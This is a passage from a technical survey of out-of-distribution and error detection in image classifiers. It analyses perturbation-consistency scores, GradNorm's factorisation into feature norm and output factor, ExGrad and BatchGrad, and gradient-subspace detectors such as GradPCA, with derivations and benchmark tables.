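To prove the inequality, suppose class $j$ overtakes the predicted class $\hat y$. Class $j$ started at least $\gamma$ behind, so it must gain at least that much on $\hat y$, which means $\Delta_j-\Delta_{\hat y}\ge\gamma$. This difference is at most $|\Delta_j|+|\Delta_{\hat y}|$, and the sum of two absolute values is at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Those squares are two of the terms in $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$, so $\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$.

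With logits (5, 2, 0), the margin is 3. The shortest displacement that produces a tie for first place lowers the first logit by 1.5 and raises the second by 1.5. Its length is about 2.12, and $\sqrt2$ times that length is 3, so no constant smaller than $\sqrt2$ would work. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a long displacement that changes all the logits by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged.

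Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on both the margin and the displacement, and only the margin can be computed from the original output. For error detection, Kalita and Singh conclude that adding label stability and confidence deviation to the logits cannot improve on the best score built from the logits alone if, among images with the same original logits, displacements are distributed the same way for correct and incorrect predictions. A method could still beat MSP without adding new information, because MSP is not necessarily the best score built from the logits.

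To check the condition, Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and tested whether the size of the displacement still separated correct from incorrect predictions. Across 84 runs, displacement size had an average AUROC of 51.5%, close to guessing. The mild changes moved the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images by similar amounts, and most of the images whose predicted class changed had small margins.

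The inequality can still be used to certify that the prediction for a new image is stable. One records the largest displacement for each image in an unlabelled set, chooses a threshold from these values, and certifies a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. The new image needs only one forward pass. At a permitted failure rate of 5%, this method certified 23% of the images, and only 0.02% of all images were certified but had their prediction flip. The guarantee covers only new images from the same distribution as the unlabelled set.

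### Finding errors on clean and corrupted images

The inequality suggests that consistency should add little to confidence on clean images, and Kalita and Singh's 201 evaluations agree. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions, in percent:

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with retrained last layers | 48 | 87.6 | 81.9 |
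| Vision transformers with retrained last layers | 36 | 89.1 | 85.5 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| Thirteen assorted networks | 39 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 85.1 | 78.6 |

Consistency did worse than MSP on average in every group, although it needed seven forward passes and MSP needed only one. Adding label stability to a model that already used MSP and the margin improved its AUROC by only 0.1 points. But averaging the confidence over several altered versions beat MSP on the fully trained networks (93.9% against 92.0%). This suggests that Bahat and Shakhnarovich's gain may also have come more from pooling several predictions than from measuring their disagreement.

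The consistency score beat the margin by 5 to 11 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise. Blur was the most useful change, and alone it reached an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blur removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But the consistency score did about 4 points worse than the margin on images that were already blurred.

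Consistency features helped most where the network was most overconfident, but combining them with confidence required training examples with the right kind of corruption. A model trained on labelled images with the same noise gained 13 points from these features, while one trained on every type of corruption except noise gained only 0.2. A noisy photograph of a cat still belongs to a familiar class for a classifier trained on cats, so even these gains are in detecting errors, not unfamiliar classes.

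### From finding errors to finding unfamiliar inputs

An error detector should flag a familiar image that the network misclassifies, whereas an OOD detector should accept it. Krumpl and colleagues tested each of their detectors on both tasks. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 84.8% for MSP, 63.2% for the nearest-neighbour detector, and 50.0% for GRAM, which compares statistics of the activations in several layers.

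GRAM was nevertheless a good OOD detector. It separated unfamiliar images from both correctly and incorrectly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 89.7%. MSP's AUROC was 90.7% when the familiar images were correctly classified, but 67.7% when they were misclassified. These averages include some very easy unfamiliar images, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet network, but they still show that consistency checks can be poor at finding errors and useful for OOD detection.

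Kalita and Singh's redundancy argument applies to OOD detection if "familiar" replaces "correct": consistency can add information only if familiar and unfamiliar images with the same logits move differently. Their figure of 51.5% doesn't settle this, because the test contained no unfamiliar images. They did run OOD tests on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, each with three random samples of images, and obtained these AUROCs in percent:

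| Score | SVHN, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Consistency score, all six changes | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Label stability | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| Change in last-layer features | 76.8 | 81.1 |

As they had predicted, the full consistency score did not beat MSP on CIFAR-100 or the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN. The noise-only version beat MSP on SVHN in 39 of 42 runs, which they had not predicted. None of the perturbation scores beat MSP on the near-OOD images.

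Small changes may still reveal differences inside the network that don't show in the predicted label. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that a slight perturbation shifts the strongest activations of a ResNet-50 more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and uses this difference for detection. This is a difference between averages, though, and Kalita and Singh's results for last-layer features show that a feature-space response to perturbation can be a weaker signal than MSP.

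## Norms of parameter gradients, and whether they are more than feature size times confidence

The detectors described so far change the image or differentiate with respect to it, but the norm of a parameter gradient can also serve as a detection score. Researchers have disagreed about which images should have the larger norm. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images because the network would have to change more to represent them. Huang and colleagues expected the opposite for their detector GradNorm. Its loss compares the prediction with a uniform distribution, and familiar images tend to get confident predictions, which are further from uniform.

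GradNorm clearly beat other post-hoc detectors on ImageNet. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that gradients were not the reason. GradNorm's score is the product of the size of the features and a measure of confidence, and an ordinary forward pass provides both.

### New features for new images

During training, an image causes a large update when the network's prediction is far from the correct label. Lee and AlRegib reason that a trained network should need only small updates for images like those it has learned from. A new image has no label, so they supply a "confounding label", which marks several classes as correct, or none. If a network trained on dogs and horses is given a photograph of a dog with the label "car", it only has to connect existing features to the new label, but for an unfamiliar image it also has to learn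 new features.

Their detector marks every class as correct and uses binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It computes one squared gradient norm for each set of weights in a ResNet-18 and passes these norms to a small second network, which classifies the image as familiar or unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it reached an AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN house numbers, compared with 97.1% for the full Mahalanobis detector and 88.3% for MSP. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 93.2%, well below the Mahalanobis detector's 99.7%.

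Lee and AlRegib trained the second network on unfamiliar images from the same dataset they used for testing, so its success shows that the gradients differ but not which images have larger ones. The direct evidence that unfamiliar images have larger gradients comes from a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits. Its gradients were much smaller for MNIST test images than for images from four other datasets, none of which closely resemble MNIST. Huang and colleagues later repeated the method on ImageNet, but trained the second network on random noise instead of real unfamiliar images. The method's average FPR95 was 70.2%, compared with 54.7% for GradNorm, although it did better on Textures (43.4% against 61.4%).

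*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original intuition and illustrates it with digits. A network that has learned only 0 and 6 has features for curves but none for straight lines, so it can only approximate a 1. If it has also learned 7, it can represent the 1 with its straight-line feature. The example resembles the familiarity hypothesis, except that it predicts a larger gradient where the hypothesis predicts weaker features.

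Lee and AlRegib's method uses a different loss from GradNorm, so their opposite intuitions need not contradict each other. They appear to because Igoe and colleagues describe both methods as using a uniform target. Lee and AlRegib's loss is binary cross-entropy with every class marked as correct, and its derivative with respect to logit $f_k$ is $(\sigma(f_k)-1)/K$, where $\sigma(f)=1/(1+e^{-f})$. Leaving out the factor $1/K$, the absolute values add up to 1.00 for the made-up familiar image A, with logits (8, 0, 0), and 0.89 for the unfamiliar image B, with logits (2, 1, 0). If all of B's logits were 3 lower, its softmax probabilities would stay the same, but the sum would rise to 2.56. An image can therefore have a large gradient under this loss just because all its logits are low. GradNorm's loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so lowering all the logits together would not affect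 it.

### GradNorm's definition and results

GradNorm starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the uniform distribution $u$ with the prediction $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\Vert\,p)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k-\log K$$

The last term is constant, so the gradient is the same as for a cross-entropy loss with a uniform target. The score is the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the weights $W$ of the last layer:

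$$S_{\mathrm{GN}}(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\Vert\,p)}{\partial W}\right\rVert_1$$

A higher score means "more familiar". At its default temperature of 1, the method has no settings to tune and needs no unfamiliar images.

Huang and colleagues tested it on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K. The unfamiliar images came from iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures. The table gives FPR95 for each set, then the two averages, all in percent. The energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, is a smoothed version of the largest logit.

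| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| ODIN, without its input step | 62.7 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 80.9 | 71.0 | 82.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 52.2 | 81.7 | 62.0 |
| GradNorm | 50.0 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 86.3 |

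GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16 points lower than the energy score's, but its AUROC was only 3.6 points higher. On a DenseNet-121, the gap was 10 points of FPR95 and less than one point of AUROC. GradNorm did worse on larger ResNets. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network lowered its AUROC from 84.6% to 78.9%. None of the four test sets targets near-OOD images the way SSB-hard and NINCO do.

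The choice of layers mattered a great deal:

| Weights included in the gradient | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, nearest the image | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Block 2 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| Block 3 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| Block 4 | 65.1 | 85.1 |
| All layers | 69.4 | 81.1 |
| Last layer only | 54.7 | 86.3 |

GradNorm got its best result from the last layer, which only combines finished features into logits. If large gradients came from a need to learn new features, one would expect the layers that extract features to be the most informative. Using only the last layer also takes little compute, because GradNorm doesn't have to propagate gradients back through the rest of the network.

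### Why the last-layer score is a product

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $f_k=\sum_i W_{ki}h_i+b_k$. Changing the weight $W_{ki}$ changes only $f_k$, at the rate $h_i$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $f_k$ is $(p_k-1/K)/T$, so

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial W_{ki}}=\frac1T\,h_i\left(p_k-\frac1K\right)$$

Every entry is a feature times a difference in probability. The sum of the absolute values therefore splits into two factors:

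$$S_{\mathrm{GN}}(x)=\frac1T\,\underbrace{\sum_i|h_i|}_{\lVert h\rVert_1}\;\underbrace{\sum_k\left|\frac1K-p_k\right|}_{V}$$

The first factor is the L1 norm of the features. The second, the output factor $V$, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. $V$ is the sum from the earlier comparison of targets, 1.33 for A and 0.66 for B. If B had features (2, 1), its feature norm would be 3 and its score 1.99. B would outrank A only if its feature norm were more than twice A's.

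The output factor $V$ is closely related to MSP. The differences $p_k-1/K$ add up to zero, so $V$ is twice the sum of the positive ones. For A and B, only the top class has a probability above one third, so $V$ is $2(p_{\hat y}-1/3)$. With ImageNet's thousand classes, every class with a probability above 0.1% adds to $V$. If a network splits its probability evenly between two dog breeds, MSP is only 0.5, but $V$ is 1.996, almost the same as for a certain prediction. GradNorm therefore avoids a weakness of MSP that Li and colleagues pointed out, namely that MSP penalizes doubt about which of a few known classes fits. On Huang and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark, $V$ alone had an AUROC of 81.7%, against 79.3% for MSP.

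With the predicted class as the target instead of the uniform distribution, the same derivation gives

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_{\hat y}}{\partial W}\right\rVert_1=\frac{2}{T}\,\lVert h\rVert_1\,(1-p_{\hat y})$$

The output factor is now 0.0013 for A and 0.67 for B, which is the reversal described earlier. If familiar images have larger features, $\lVert h\rVert_1$ raises their scores while $1-p_{\hat y}$ lowers them. With a uniform target, both factors raise their scores. This helps explain why changing the target did more than reverse the ranking in the ImageNet tests. Even with the sign corrected, the predicted-class version's FPR95 on SUN was 48 points higher than GradNorm's.

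Huang and colleagues derived the factorisation themselves and tested the factors separately. The feature norm alone had an average FPR95 of 71.0% and $V$ alone had 73.2%, while the product had 54.7%. They concluded that GradNorm works because it combines information from the features and the output.

The formula also explains their temperature experiments. At a very low temperature, the softmax gives the top class almost all the probability, so $V$ is nearly constant and only the feature norm affects the ranking. At $T=0.0625$, the AUROC was within 0.1 points of the feature norm's own 74.7%. At $T=1024$, it was 76.8%. Huang and colleagues attribute this loss to $V$ shrinking towards zero, but shrinking every image's score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. The loss more likely occurs because $V$ becomes proportional to the average distance of the logits from their mean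 at high temperatures, so it reflects the spread of all thousand logits, most of which belong to classes irrelevant to the image.

The choice of norm also affects both factors, because the $L_q$ norm of this kind of product is the product of the factors' $L_q$ norms. Average FPR95 rose from 54.7% to 76.8% with the L2 norm, and to 83.6% with the largest-entry norm, worse than MSP's 77.0%. The largest-entry norm reduces the score to the largest feature times, in nearly all cases, the top probability minus $1/K$, so it discards all the other features and probabilities.

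*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) wrongly describes GradNorm as a gradient with respect to the features that tends to be larger for unfamiliar images. GradNorm uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and its norm tends to be larger for familiar images. A gradient with respect to the features would be $\sum_k(p_k-1/K)\,w_k$, where $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$. It doesn't contain the feature norm as a factor, so it would be a different detector.

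### ExGrad and the argument against gradients

Igoe and colleagues used the same factorisation to argue that GradNorm's success does not depend on gradients. If the detector only multiplies a feature norm by a function of the probabilities, one can choose both parts directly. To check whether anything about GradNorm's particular gradient was special, they also invented a competitor, ExGrad. It computes the gradient norm for each possible label and averages the norms using the network's own probabilities:

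$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x)=\sum_{y}p_y\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_y(x)\big\rVert_1$$

For label $y$, the last-layer norm is $2\lVert h\rVert_1(1-p_y)/T$. ExGrad's last-layer version is therefore

$$S_{\mathrm{EG}}(x)=\frac2T\,\lVert h\rVert_1\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

Here the output factor is 0.0013 for A and 0.49 for B, so a high score means "unfamiliar", the opposite of GradNorm.

ExGrad averages the norms of the gradients because averaging the gradients themselves would give $\sum_y p_y\nabla\log p_y=\nabla\sum_y p_y$, which is zero for every image since the probabilities add up to 1. Igoe and colleagues nevertheless list the norm of this average as a score, with a mean AUROC of 72.5% for all layers and 74.1% for the last. With exact arithmetic, the score would be zero for every image and its AUROC would be 50%, so these figures must reflect rounding errors or a different calculation.

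The main comparison used networks trained on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, with each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC in percent for last-layer gradients and for GradNorm's output factor without the feature norm:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | GradNorm | ExGrad | GradNorm's output factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 97.4 |
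| MNIST | SVHN | 97.1 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 73.5 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Average | | 90.6 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

The output factor alone had the highest average, with MSP close behind at 93.2%. On average, then, the feature norm made GradNorm worse, and neither gradient score beat a simple function of the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though, the feature norm raised GradNorm's AUROC by almost five points, while ExGrad did slightly worse than its own output factor. On SVHN against MNIST, the norm lowered GradNorm's AUROC and raised ExGrad's. This pattern would make sense if unfamiliar images had smaller features in the CIFAR-10 network and larger ones in the SVHN network, because the two detectors use the norm in opposite directions.

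Six pairs from three datasets are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and none of the pairs is near-OOD. MNIST and SVHN contain the same ten digits, so the two pairs that combine them test a change of style. Under a class-based definition, neither dataset would be OOD for a model trained on the other.

ImageNet gave a different answer. Igoe and colleagues used the same benchmark and network as Huang and colleagues, and multiplied several output scores by the feature norm. The average AUROCs in percent were:

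| Output score | Alone | Times the feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| GradNorm's output factor | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| One minus ExGrad's output factor | 79.9 | 74.8 |

The feature norm improved the first three scores, so the finding that the output factor does better alone does not carry over to ImageNet. The claim that gradients are unnecessary does carry over, because energy times the feature norm, which contains no derivative, beat GradNorm on all four unfamiliar datasets. Raising the features to a fractional power (the $L_{0.3}$ norm) brought the average to 91.7%, though Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this norm using the test images.

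ExGrad itself reached only 69.4%. Igoe and colleagues could not explain why it and the last row of the table did not fit the pattern. A likely reason for ExGrad's result is the conflict between its two factors, because familiar ImageNet images tend to have larger features. The last row is harder to explain, because reversing the output factor removes the conflict. Its results on all four datasets are within about half a point of those Huang and colleagues obtained with the feature norm alone, so the output factor seems to have had almost no effect on the ranking. Averaging over the thousand classes instead of summing would have this effect, but the formula in the paper uses a sum.

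### Gradients of earlier layers

The factorisation settles the matter only for the last layer. Consider an earlier, fully connected layer that receives activations $a_i$ and passes on weighted sums $z_j$. At $T=1$, the L1 norm of GradNorm's gradient for this layer is

$$\Big(\sum_i|a_i|\Big)\sum_j\left|\sum_k\Big(p_k-\frac1K\Big)\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_j}\right|$$

For an earlier layer, the second factor also contains derivatives of the logits, which depend on which units are active in later layers. This factor can therefore differ between two images with the same last-layer features and probabilities. The gradient norm of a convolutional layer does not split into these two factors, because the layer applies the same weights at many positions and the gradient sums the contributions from all of them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether gradients of earlier layers are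 useful for detection.

In Igoe and colleagues' experiments, including all layers lowered GradNorm's average AUROC from 90.6% to 89.2% and left ExGrad's almost unchanged. But GradNorm did better with all layers on three of the six dataset pairs. On CIFAR-10 against MNIST, it reached 94.3% with all layers, compared with 91.3% for the last layer and 92.8% for the output factor alone. Huang and colleagues' larger drop on ImageNet is hard to interpret because a single norm over all the weights depends most on the layers with the largest total gradients, even if other layers separate the images better. Block 4 alone did better than all layers together, which fits this explanation.

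Igoe and colleagues also tested the intuition about new features more directly. They objected that GradNorm's loss involves a single image, so the network could reduce it without learning anything general. Their score, BatchGrad, adds one training image from each class to the loss, so that a change to the weights would also have to fit those images. If unfamiliar images required new features, they argued, gradients from all layers should now detect them better than gradients from the last layer alone. Instead, the last layer did better, with an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 78.7% for all layers.

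Almost all of this difference came from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version scored 50.5% and 50.2%. On the other four pairs, the two versions were within three points of each other. The formula suggests a possible reason for the collapse. Let $g_0$ be the combined gradient of the added training images, which does not depend on the test image:

$$S_{\mathrm{BG}}(x)=\sum_y p_y\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log p_y(x)+g_0\big\rVert_1$$

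If $g_0$ is larger in magnitude than the test image's gradient at every weight, it determines the sign of every entry. The test image's contributions then average to zero, as they do when the gradients are averaged before taking the norm, and the score is $\lVert g_0\rVert_1$ for every image. The AUROC would then be 50% even if the gradient contained useful information. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the intuition about new features, although it doesn't support the intuition either.

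Other evidence on earlier layers is mixed. In semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) found that gradients of the second-to-last layer detected unfamiliar objects worse than gradients of the last. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used both the direction and size of full-network gradients, and reduced average FPR95 on ImageNet by 11 points compared with the best competing method. This result doesn't show that the norm alone is a good score, but it suggests that gradients contain information beyond the features and probabilities of the last layer.

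A statistical argument also supports using the norm over all layers. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, start from the fact that limited training data leave a network's weights uncertain. If $g=\nabla_\theta p_c$ is the gradient of one class's probability and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the uncertain weights, then the variance this causes in the probability is approximately

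$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_c]\approx g^{\top}\Sigma\,g\approx\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$$

The second step assumes that the weights are independent and equally uncertain. Large gradients then indicate uncertainty due to a lack of data, which agrees with Lee and AlRegib's direction. Grünefeld and colleagues treat ambiguity in the question itself as a separate quantity, $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is one term of ExGrad's output factor.

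Grünefeld and colleagues tested these estimates on language models by predicting which answers were correct. Combining the two estimates gave a mean AUROC of 63% on TruthfulQA, whose questions have plausible but false answers. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the result was close to chance. They deliberately avoided OOD detection as a test of their method, so their derivation gives a reason to use the norm but no evidence that it detects new classes.

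### When the feature norm helps

Xie and colleagues note that it is still unclear why unfamiliar data has smaller gradients in GradNorm. For the last layer, the factorisation reduces this to two simpler questions, why unfamiliar images get less confident predictions and why they have smaller features. One possible answer to both is the familiarity hypothesis, that an image with fewer known patterns activates fewer features. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that the difference in feature norm develops during training and persists even when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks all the features.

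The difference isn't universal, and the last layer may not be the best place to measure it. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the norm from an earlier block can better separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They note that cross-entropy training forces the last feature vector to be large, and that unfamiliar images can also activate a network's filters. They choose the block using only familiar images, selecting the one with the largest ratio of the original images' norms to the norms of altered versions that stand in for unfamiliar images.

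*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested the norm's value by removing it. The experiment divides each feature vector by a power of its length before the last layer computes the logits:

$$\tilde h=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the vectors unchanged, while $\alpha=1$ gives them all length 1, so they differ only in direction. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-18s, averaged over OpenOOD's near and far datasets. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, and FOLD, the paper's own detector, uses second derivatives with respect to the features.

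| Score | CIFAR-10, no normalisation | CIFAR-10, full | ImageNet-200, no normalisation | ImageNet-200, partial | ImageNet-200, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.8 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 62.3 |
| FOLD | 89.7 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 62.2 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the feature norm improved all three scores. On ImageNet-200, it barely changed MSP but made the other two much worse, along with the energy score, which fell from 87.5% to 64.9%. According to the paper, direction is enough to separate a few simple classes, and large norms mainly add false confidence, but with more varied classes the norm contains information that direction lacks.

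MSP's result suggests that lost information is not the whole explanation. Dividing the features by their length also makes the logits much smaller, as a high temperature would. When the logits are small, the energy score is approximately $\log K$ plus the average logit, and with 200 classes the top logit has little influence on that average. MSP still depends on the gap between the top logit and the rest. Part of the damage on ImageNet-200 may therefore come from the change of scale. Rescaling all the normalised vectors to the average original length would separate the two effects. Igoe and colleagues' ImageNet experiments do not have this problem, because they multiply the score by the norm without changing the logits. The norm clearly helped in those experiments.

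The CIFAR-10 column may explain why GradNorm does badly on CIFAR-10 in OpenOOD's tests, but this is an inference, because the normalisation experiment did not include GradNorm. When a prediction is confident, the output factor is close to its maximum of $2(1-1/K)$, so GradNorm ranks confidently classified images almost entirely by feature norm. If the norm is misleading for a CIFAR-10 network, it will degrade GradNorm more than MSP, which depends on the norm only through the probabilities.

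The familiar dataset alone does not explain whether the norm is useful, because the network and the unfamiliar images matter too. In Huang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a ResNet-20, GradNorm had the lowest average FPR95 of the five detectors, 28.4% against 37.2% for the next best. Its AUROC was higher than energy's on SVHN (96.7% against 92.0%) but lower on the scenes of Places365 (85.2% against 90.6%). Igoe and colleagues also found that the norm helped a CIFAR-10 network to detect SVHN. Neither of these CIFAR-10 experiments included near-OOD images such as those of CIFAR-100.

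Feature norms can also cause errors in detectors based on distance or density. The Mahalanobis detector can classify unfamiliar images as familiar when their feature vectors are short. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shrank the features of unfamiliar images to about half their original length, and the detector accepted all of them. Normalising the features greatly improved detection. The paper also reports feature norms that violate the assumption behind norm-based detectors, and suggests that such detectors may need special training. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a detector could reject a perfect photograph of a cat because its feature norm is unusually high.

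Training can make the feature norm more useful. *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas et al., 2023) normalises the features of ResNets during training but not at test time. The feature norm was then a good indicator of uncertainty, much better than in networks trained without normalisation. *T2FNorm* (2024) also normalises features during training and computes the detection score from unnormalised features. Both methods require training a new network, so they don't help a post-hoc detector that has to work with an existing one.

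The arrangement of a network's features may give some indication of how well gradient-based scores will work on it. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It also measured neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained networks to gather the features of each class tightly around their mean and to space the class means evenly. Gradient-based scores were more competitive when the features had collapsed less, while scores based on class prototypes and decision boundaries did better when they had collapsed more.

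## Directions of gradients: comparing an input with the training set's gradient subspace

A gradient's norm measures only its length, so a norm-based detector such as GradNorm gives two images the same score if their gradients are equally long, even if those gradients would change quite different weights. Subspace detectors also use the gradient's direction, on the assumption that the gradients of familiar images point in relatively few directions. They learn those directions from the training set and measure how much of a new image's gradient lies along them.

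### Projecting a gradient onto familiar directions

The general recipe has four steps:

1. Compute a parameter gradient for each training image, or for a sample of them, and subtract the average gradient.
2. Find the principal directions, meaning the perpendicular directions along which these gradients vary most. This is principal component analysis (PCA). Keep the first $k$ directions as the columns of a matrix $U$.
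3. Compute the test image's gradient, subtract the same average to get $g$, and project it onto the kept directions: $\mathcal{P}g=UU^{\top}g$.
4. Turn the projection into a score.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and its training gradients, after subtraction of the average, are (8, 6), (4, 3), (−4, −3) and (−8, −6). They all lie along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The projection splits a test gradient into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it:

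| Test gradient | Length | Length inside the subspace | Length outside | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.28 |
| (16, −12) | 20 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 0.28 |

The first two gradients have the same length and the same L1 norm, but the first fits the training data far better. The third has the same direction as the second and is four times as long. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) scores an image by the length of its gradient's projection onto the subspace, which would make the third gradient look the most familiar. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) divides the projection's length by the gradient's length. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection, so it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

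### The neural tangent kernel and GradPCA

Ordinary PCA on gradients needs a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which is impossible to store for a network with millions of weights. The alternative is a table with one row and one column per training image. For a network with a single output $f$, its entries are the inner products of the images' gradients:

$$\Theta_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

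This table is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK). It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the larger matrix, and its eigenvectors are enough to reconstruct the principal directions.

The kernel also describes how learning spreads from one image to another. A small training step of size $\eta$ on image $x_j$ changes the weights along $\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$, so the output for $x_i$ changes by about

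$$\Delta f(x_i)\approx-\eta\,\frac{dL}{df(x_j)}\,\Theta_{ij}$$

If $\Theta_{ij}$ is near zero, learning from one image barely affects the network's output on the other. In well-trained classifiers, entries tend to be large for two images of the same class and small for images of different classes. Researchers call this NTK alignment. When the images are sorted by class, the large entries form blocks along the diagonal, as Seleznova and colleagues show for three networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

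GradPCA uses this structure to shrink the calculation. If every image of class $k$ had exactly the same gradient $g^k$, all the training gradients would lie in the space spanned by $C$ vectors, where $C$ is the number of classes. Each block of the kernel would contain a single repeated number, $g^k\cdot g^l$. If the classes were also equally large, the class-mean gradients would give the same principal directions as the whole training set. This argument requires only that images of one class have nearly the same gradient, so the kernel entries between classes can be nonzero.

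The detector therefore computes one mean gradient per class, subtracts their overall mean $\bar g$, and finds the eigenvectors of a $C\times C$ table of inner products. For ImageNet-1K this table has a thousand rows instead of more than a million. GradPCA keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variation and computes

$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert\mathcal{P}(\nabla_\theta f(x)-\bar g)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x)-\bar g\rVert}$$

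A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. The default version uses only the last layer's weights and needs the training labels, but no unfamiliar images.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Seleznova and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for an input to be unfamiliar. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that a detector projects, such as a gradient, and let $S=\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\phi(X)^{\top}]$ be its second-moment matrix over familiar inputs $X$. If $\phi$ is continuous at $x$ and $\phi(x)$ is outside the range of $S$, then $x$ is outside the support of the familiar distribution.

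The proof is short. Since $v$ lies outside the range,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\phi(X))^2\big]=v^{\top}Sv=0$$

so $v\cdot\phi$ is zero for almost every familiar input. But at $x$ it equals $\lVert v\rVert^2$, which is positive, and by continuity it stays positive for all inputs close enough to $x$. Familiar inputs therefore have probability zero of falling near $x$.

In practice, one has only an estimate $\hat S$. Suppose that $S$ has rank exactly $C$, with smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_C$, and that the estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$. The input is then certainly unfamiliar if

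$$\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathcal{P}}\phi(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}<1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_C-\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\lambda_C$, the squared share inside the subspace has to be below 0.78. This limit falls to zero when $\epsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, and the theorem then can't be used to certify any input. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ for a real network, so this guarantee doesn't cover the threshold GradPCA uses in practice.

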